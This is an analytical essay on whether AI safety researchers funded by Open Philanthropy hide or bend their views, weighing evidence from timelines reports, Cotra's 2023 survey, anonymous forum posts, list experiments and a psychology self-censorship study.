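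That is a real lean, but funder pressure is only one possible cause. Cotra also considered estimates from six other areas of computing, which ranged from 13 to 36 months, and five of her six assumptions fall within that range. Progress on one old image test may also be a poor guide to progress toward a system that can transform the economy. The former grantee who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI thought the report's main error was its failure to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

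Open Philanthropy's Tom Davidson pointed out that omission in his report on takeoff speeds, meaning how quickly AI would go from doing a modest share of intellectual work to doing nearly all of it. The report implied significantly shorter timelines than Cotra's. It came out two months after ChatGPT, but its basic model existed by December 2021, and someone who worked on the engineering recalled that the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT's release.

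If that is right, the popularity of short timelines after ChatGPT can't have shaped the report's conclusions. The report would also be evidence that the funder's staff were free to work on views that Yudkowsky thought it had sidelined. It doesn't quite meet his standard, though, because he asked whether Open Philanthropy had put money or publicity behind such views before ChatGPT, and the report was not yet public. Somebody could also have chosen to hold back the nearly finished report, but the more ordinary explanation for the delay is that Open Philanthropy's large reports usually took over a year and went through slow expert review before publication.

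### A funder that would not say what it thought

The Open Philanthropy staff member in the section on quiet topics declined to give a grantee an opinion because grantees can't lean toward a view they don't know. The grantee, the former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, found this frustrating and argued at the time that people at the centre had strong opinions and wouldn't adopt the funder's without question.

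The refusal is good evidence that at least one person at Open Philanthropy saw the danger and tried to prevent it, but weaker evidence that the attempt worked. The former grantee conceded that researchers might have conformed anyway, and from 2020 onward anyone who wanted to know the funder's views on timelines could find Cotra's estimate in her report. Yudkowsky, by contrast, recalls staff telling MIRI which premises to address if it wanted money. Both memories could be accurate if different staff members handled the question differently.

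The former grantee saw a lot of deference to Open Philanthropy in some communities, but attributed it more to the organisation's reputation for clear thinking than to its money. They thought Yudkowsky's followers deferred to him for similar reasons, and that both groups underestimated how much they deferred. Yudkowsky has no comparable grant budget, so if his followers lean toward his views as strongly as grantees lean toward Open Philanthropy's, money would not be needed to explain either group's leaning.

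### The cost of fitting both directions

Yudkowsky's first theory was that paid forecasters tell the funder what it already believes. After the objection about direction, he proposed that they tell it something more cautious. Each theory is reasonable alone, but having to switch from one to the other should lower confidence that funding biased the forecasts. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that before seeing the tournament's results, someone thought there was a 20 per cent chance that funding had biased the forecasts, divided among three versions of the theory.

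| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of forecasts more cautious than the funder | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding had no effect | 80% | 70% | 91% |
| It pulled forecasts toward the funder's view | 12% | 10% | 2% |
| It rewarded extra caution | 5% | 80% | 6.5% |
| It rewarded extra boldness | 3% | 10% | 0.5% |

The version that rewards caution predicted the result better than honest error did, and its probability rises from 5 to 6.5 per cent. But the total probability of all three versions falls from 20 to 9 per cent, because most of the original 20 belonged to a version that predicted the opposite. Someone who still gives the idea of bent forecasts 20 per cent because one version fits has moved the failed version's probability to the one that fits, without evidence.

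Leaving the direction open doesn't help either. If the theory is only that funding bends forecasts one way or the other, the predicted probability has to be split between the two directions. With an even split, cautious forecasts have a probability of 50 per cent under this theory and 70 per cent under honest error, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.7. Neither result can support the theory much, though both are compatible with it.

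The contest alone can't make up for the loss, because Yudkowsky used its outcome to explain why forecasters might have leaned toward caution. He wrote that anyone who understood the organisation could have predicted that outcome. If he or anyone else recorded that prediction before the winners were announced in September 2023, the six prizes would be much stronger evidence for his theory.

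## Comparing private and public statements

Funded work can lean toward a funder's view without anyone hiding anything. To find hidden views, we have to compare what people say in public with what they say where the funder can't hear them. This is the most direct of the six tests because chilling makes public and private statements differ, while sincere agreement does not, whether it comes from argument, selection or deference.

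Private and public statements can also differ for reasons unrelated to funding, so the comparison needs a control topic. Suppose investigators obtain private remarks by 100 grantees about one funding decision, and find that 15 were harsher in private than in public and 5 were harsher in public. If moods and changes of mind caused all the mismatches, a split at least this lopsided in that direction would occur about 2 per cent of the time. But people are also blunter in private about subjects that have nothing to do with grants. If the same 100 people split 12 to 6 on a control topic, ordinary politeness accounts for 6 of the 10 extra people who were harsher in private, leaving only 4 to attribute to the funder's stake.

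### Private documents

The best evidence is a message or draft whose writer never expected it to become public. But whoever releases such documents may pick the most damaging ones, and people writing to an angry friend may exaggerate their own anger. Both make the gap between private and public statements look larger than it is. Cautious people make it look smaller, because they raise their worst complaints in conversation or write only to colleagues who depend on the same funder. A complete archive, such as every message on a mailing list over two years, is therefore much better evidence than a few striking emails.

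Investigators should look at employers as well as funders, as a case from a neighbouring field shows. A researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities wrote to Open Philanthropy that effective altruists should not fund many researchers on wild animal welfare, because he did not find the area very promising. He later said in public that his managers had told him off for the email, which prompted the forum poll *How much pressure do you feel against externally expressing…*. His managers may have been worried about grants, or may have disliked an employee seeming to speak for everyone. If grants were the reason, a funder could honestly report that it welcomes candour while its grantees discourage their staff from being candid.

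Most of the private documents available from AI safety, such as Oliver Habryka's messages about closing the Lightcone offices, are ones their writers chose to publish. They can show when one person held an opinion, but not how many others shared it.

### Dated hashes

A hash, the short code that can later prove how old a text is, hides a short opinion poorly. If a grantee posts the code for "Good Ventures was wrong to drop digital minds", a colleague could compute the codes for a few thousand likely criticisms and look for a match. To prevent this, she should add a long random string to the text before computing the code, and keep a copy of the combined text.

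Hashes can also exaggerate the gap between private and public statements. Someone could post hashes of ten conflicting opinions and later reveal only the one that turns out to be useful. A hash is stronger evidence if its author said at the start how many there were and later revealed all the texts. A matching hash proves that the text existed when the hash was posted, but not that the writer believed it or withheld it out of fear, so the text itself should give the reason for not publishing. This method also leaves out anyone who stays too frightened to reveal the text.

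Nobody appears to have revealed a hashed criticism of an AI safety funder. The commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* wished more people would post hashes but did not offer one. A hash would have been useful in that discussion, where readers had to take a participant's word for how old Tom Davidson's model of AI progress was.

### The survey Open Philanthropy ran in 2023

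In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted to fund research on what large language models can do in the real world. She thought better measurements might speed up AI development, for example by attracting investment, but that the benefits outweighed this risk. To check that she wasn't overriding the judgement of most informed people, she emailed 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI. Cotra gives the results in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study LLM capabilities* (2023) (RFPs are requests for proposals).

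Thirty people replied. Seventeen let her say that they had taken part, and eight of those also let her publish their answers.

| Overall view of the funding plan | All 30 | The 8 who published answers | The other 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| Lean positive | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| No idea | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Lean negative | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cotra concluded that 29 of the 30 respondents (97 per cent) would not vote to stop the plan, including the four who had no idea. About 37 per cent felt torn when asked for their first instinct. Still, she had good grounds for thinking that most of the people she asked did not want to stop her, because even if all 17 who didn't reply had been opposed, the total would have been 18 opponents out of 47.

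The survey is a weak test of fear, though Cotra did not design it as one. She had influence over grants, the answers were not anonymous, and she began her email by saying what she wanted to launch and why she thought it worthwhile. Some respondents might have hoped to apply for the money. Frightened people and people who agreed would both have answered yes, so the yes votes have a likelihood ratio close to 1. One commenter thought an independent party should have run the survey and chosen whom to ask. Cotra had tried to cover the main schools of thought, but the respondents included her colleague Luke Muehlhauser and her husband, Paul Christiano. She barred the evaluation team at Christiano's organisation from applying.

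The published answers also don't help much, because all 30 people had already given their answers to Open Philanthropy. Comparing the eight who published with the 22 who didn't could reveal a fear of the public, but not of the funder. The eight were about as favourable as the others (88 per cent against 82), and a larger share of them felt torn (four of eight against seven of 22).

A few respondents did express doubts to the funder on the record. Nate Soares of MIRI had no idea whether the plan was good and thought there was a good chance such tests would create a false sense of security. Habryka leaned positive but said paying for a $5 million training run would be bad. Both were already known as critics, so their answers are weak evidence about junior researchers.

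The survey also shows how private and public statements can differ when nobody is hiding anything. Only 16 people had a positive first instinct, but 25 were positive or leaned positive overall. Someone might tell a friend that a plan makes them uneasy, then publicly support it on balance, and mean both. Investigators should therefore compare private and public statements of the same kind of judgement.

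### What anonymous surveys miss

Taking the funder out of the survey and removing names would help, but perhaps not enough. A former funder wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that even anonymous surveys don't reveal what grantees really think. A specific complaint usually makes it obvious which grant it concerns, and therefore who made it, so a cautious respondent may leave out the details that would make the complaint useful.

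The former funder also noticed that nobody seemed to be asking why Open Philanthropy had awarded $70 million to the Gates Foundation, which had an endowment of $55 billion. The only criticism the former funder had seen came from another funder that did not need Open Philanthropy's money. The former funder acknowledged that there might be a good reason for the grant, and thought Open Philanthropy welcomed criticism more than almost any other philanthropy did.

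Since 2023 several people have tried to survey fear of speaking out in this community, but none appears to have published figures on fear of funders. The poll that followed the Rethink Priorities email asked about disagreeing with a manager or organisation, and offered five answers from no pressure to extreme pressure. Anyone could read the replies. The poll's author, who had publicly questioned the value of his own organisation's work, reported mild pressure and no trouble renewing his contract.

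The Institute for Classical Dialogue's survey *“Prestige Tax”* asks junior and mid-level staff at AI safety organisations what they hold back. It suggests reputational risk, lack of confidence and fear of wasting senior colleagues' time as possible reasons. Separating these is useful because only reputational risk could easily involve a funder. But the survey's title will probably attract people who already feel that prestige discourages them from speaking.

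In a third survey, the employee-protection nonprofit AIWI asks staff at leading AI companies what stops them from raising concerns. AIWI promises to collect no metadata, yet it also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, to catch impostors. A nervous employee who noticed both statements might decide not to take part. This survey is about employers, but funders' surveys would face the same problem.

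### List experiments

A list experiment offers more protection, because nobody has to give an opinion on the sensitive statement by itself. Investigators randomly divide people into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "My main funder's strategy is a serious mistake". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with.

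Suppose people in the first group agree with 1.8 statements on average, and people in the second with 2.1. Because the groups are otherwise alike, the extra 0.3 should come from the fifth statement, which implies that 30 per cent of people agree with it. If only 10 per cent agree when investigators ask directly, about 20 per cent of all respondents are hiding their view even from an ordinary survey.

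This protection costs a lot of precision. With 200 people in each group, and a standard deviation of 1 in the number of statements they agree with, the 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(1²/200 + 1²/200) ≈ 0.20,

or about 20 percentage points. The true share could be anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent, so the experiment could barely tell 30 per cent from the 10 per cent who admit it. Asking all 400 people directly would give a margin of less than 5 points, though some of them would lie. Halving the list experiment's margin would take 1,600 people, which a field as small as AI safety would struggle to supply. Comparing funded with unfunded researchers would need even more.

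The totals vary less if two of the harmless statements contradict each other, because most people will agree with exactly one of them. A standard deviation of 0.5 would cut the margin of error to 10 points with the same 400 people. The contradictory pair would also leave fewer people agreeing with all five statements, which matters because a total of five reveals a person's answer to the sensitive one. But a list experiment can't show why people hide a view, so investigators would still need a second list with a control topic.

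### A benchmark from psychology

A survey of AI safety researchers would be easier to interpret alongside figures from another field. For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024) invited 4,603 professors in late 2021, and 470 answered. At that response rate, 400 answers from AI safety researchers would require about 3,900 invitations.

Professors rated how much they believed each of ten controversial claims, such as that the social sciences discriminate against conservatives. They also rated how reluctant they would be to share their belief about each claim at a professional event, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely). Average reluctance ranged from 26 to 50 across the claims and was about 40 overall.

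For nine of the ten claims, professors who believed the claim more strongly were more reluctant to speak, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.50. Public discussion would understate how many people held those beliefs. Because some reluctance is normal everywhere, this pattern is more useful for AI safety than the average reluctance of 40. If researchers who doubt a funder's strategy are much more reluctant to discuss it than its supporters are, that is better evidence of chilling than a high average across all researchers.

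Professors also rated the risks of sharing their beliefs. Their ratings averaged 64 for attacks on social media, 55 for ostracism, and 45 for damage to their careers, including their chances of grants. The average for being fired was only 18, but about 60 per cent saw at least some risk of it. Actual punishment seems to be rarer. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) cites a national survey in which 4 to 11 per cent of US faculty reported being disciplined, or threatened with discipline, over their teaching or research. The two surveys asked different people different questions, and punishment could be rare partly because people don't share their beliefs.

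Professors also reported little support for punishing colleagues, with an average rating of 15 out of 100 for ostracising someone who reached highly taboo conclusions. Clark and colleagues suggest that professors may overestimate how many of their peers would punish them, or may be reacting to the few who would. Grantees could likewise overestimate the chance that a funder would punish them, or be reacting to a small chance that it would.

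Tenured professors were about as reluctant as untenured ones (40.0 against 40.6) and no less afraid of any consequence. Job security does not protect against ostracism or name-calling. If AI safety researchers mostly fear their peers, leaving a funder's grant would not make them much more candid, and the test based on people who leave would detect little even if people were hiding a lot.

Clark and colleagues measured how reluctant people said they were, not what they had said in public. The researchers think some people may have hidden their views even from an anonymous survey. They suggest handing out unmarked paper forms at conferences and collecting them in sealed envelopes. AI safety conferences could do the same, as long as the funder doesn't collect the envelopes.

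### Anonymous accounts

Anonymous posts can contain objections that people might not put in a survey. In February 2023 an employee of an organisation with significant Open Philanthropy funding published *Why People Use Burner Accounts* on the Effective Altruism Forum. A burner account is a temporary account used to hide someone's identity. About two years earlier, the employee had noticed what they saw as a mixing of grants and romantic relationships. It troubled them, but they said nothing for fear of being blacklisted. They liked to think that Open Philanthropy had no blacklist, but they considered even a 1 to 20 per cent chance of one too great a risk when their salary depended on its money.

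That matches the definition of chilling almost exactly, although readers can't check who wrote it. One claim they could check, that Open Philanthropy had bailed out a conference after it overspent, was wrong. The organiser, who gave a first name, replied that funders had approved all three of the event's grants between February and July 2022, before it took place in August, and the author withdrew the claim. The mistake is a reason to doubt the author's other allegations, but not the author's fear, since people can be afraid to express a mistaken belief.

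A count of anonymous critics can overstate fear of funders. Aggrieved people have more reason to post, and one person can run several accounts. In the comments on *The number of burner accounts is too damn high* (2023), one participant suspected that people cite professional retaliation because it sounds more respectable than a fear of looking foolish. Another worried that each anonymous post makes speaking openly seem more dangerous, which leads to more anonymous posts. A third used a burner account only because of journalists, and would happily say the same things at a local effective altruism meeting.

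One participant in the same discussion had criticised 11 organisations, including Open Philanthropy, and thought they had personally gained more than they had lost by it. But critics who fared worse may have left the forum. Another participant replied to such reassurance that it is easy for a leader to promise not to punish anyone. Elsewhere on the forum, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker writing about anonymity said they tried not to penalise people for their beliefs, but sympathised with anyone who felt vulnerable because only one funder suited their work.

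Anonymous writers also leave things out. *Doing EA Better* (2023), a long critique of the effective altruism movement, offered further details only to the extent that they wouldn't expose its writers or other people. The person behind the burner account said that backing up one opinion would take more than 20 anecdotes, some of which might reveal the writer's identity.

Also in 2023, a post called *Criticism Thread* invited people to say what Open Philanthropy should improve, because the forum had few specific criticisms of it. The post argued that close personal ties to Open Philanthropy's staff seemed almost necessary to get funding for technical research. Most of the eight comments corrected or questioned that argument. One pointed out that people who work on AI safety would naturally both meet Open Philanthropy's staff and receive its grants. Only three comments raised new points, which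 were milder. They said that Open Philanthropy was slow to publish its ideas, did not explain how it divided money between causes, and might do better outside the San Francisco Bay Area.

A thread of eight comments is too short to show whether anonymity made people more candid. Even if four of the comments had been anonymous and all three new criticisms had come from those four, a split like that would happen by chance about 7 per cent of the time. A better comparison would cover several years of comments about the funder and separate real names, long-standing pseudonyms and burner accounts. Regular pseudonymous writers have a reputation to protect, so their claims deserve more trust than those from burner accounts.

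### Second-hand reports

Reports of what other people said in private are the weakest source. These include the fears that Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp reported and several later accounts. Ozzie Gooen, in *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA*, writes that people seem especially nervous around funders, and that upsetting one "can feel like a lifetime ban" from senior positions in the movement. Several people had given him good new objections in person but seemed reluctant to post them. A commenter on his post reported meeting many people who doubted longtermism but had decided it wasn't smart to say so. *Speak the truth even if your voice trembles* also lists annoying an important funder among the fears that shape what people discuss.

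Secondhand accounts of private doubts can't simply be added together. If three people each report hearing doubts from ten others, there could be anywhere from 10 to 30 doubters, depending on how many of the same people they heard from. Someone retelling a conversation may also say that a friend was afraid to write up an objection when she had said only that she had no time. But the accounts can also miss doubters, because the most frightened people may confide in nobody, or only in people who keep quiet to protect them.

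What people say about themselves is more reliable. Gooen had worked in funding and knew many of the funders personally, yet they made him very nervous. A blogger critical of effective altruism replied that the movement regularly invited them to speak and that its members took criticism better than many other communities. The blogger added that they could not speak for critics in other positions. Anyone who hears private doubts could make them more useful as evidence by asking the doubter to write them down, date them and post a hash of the text.
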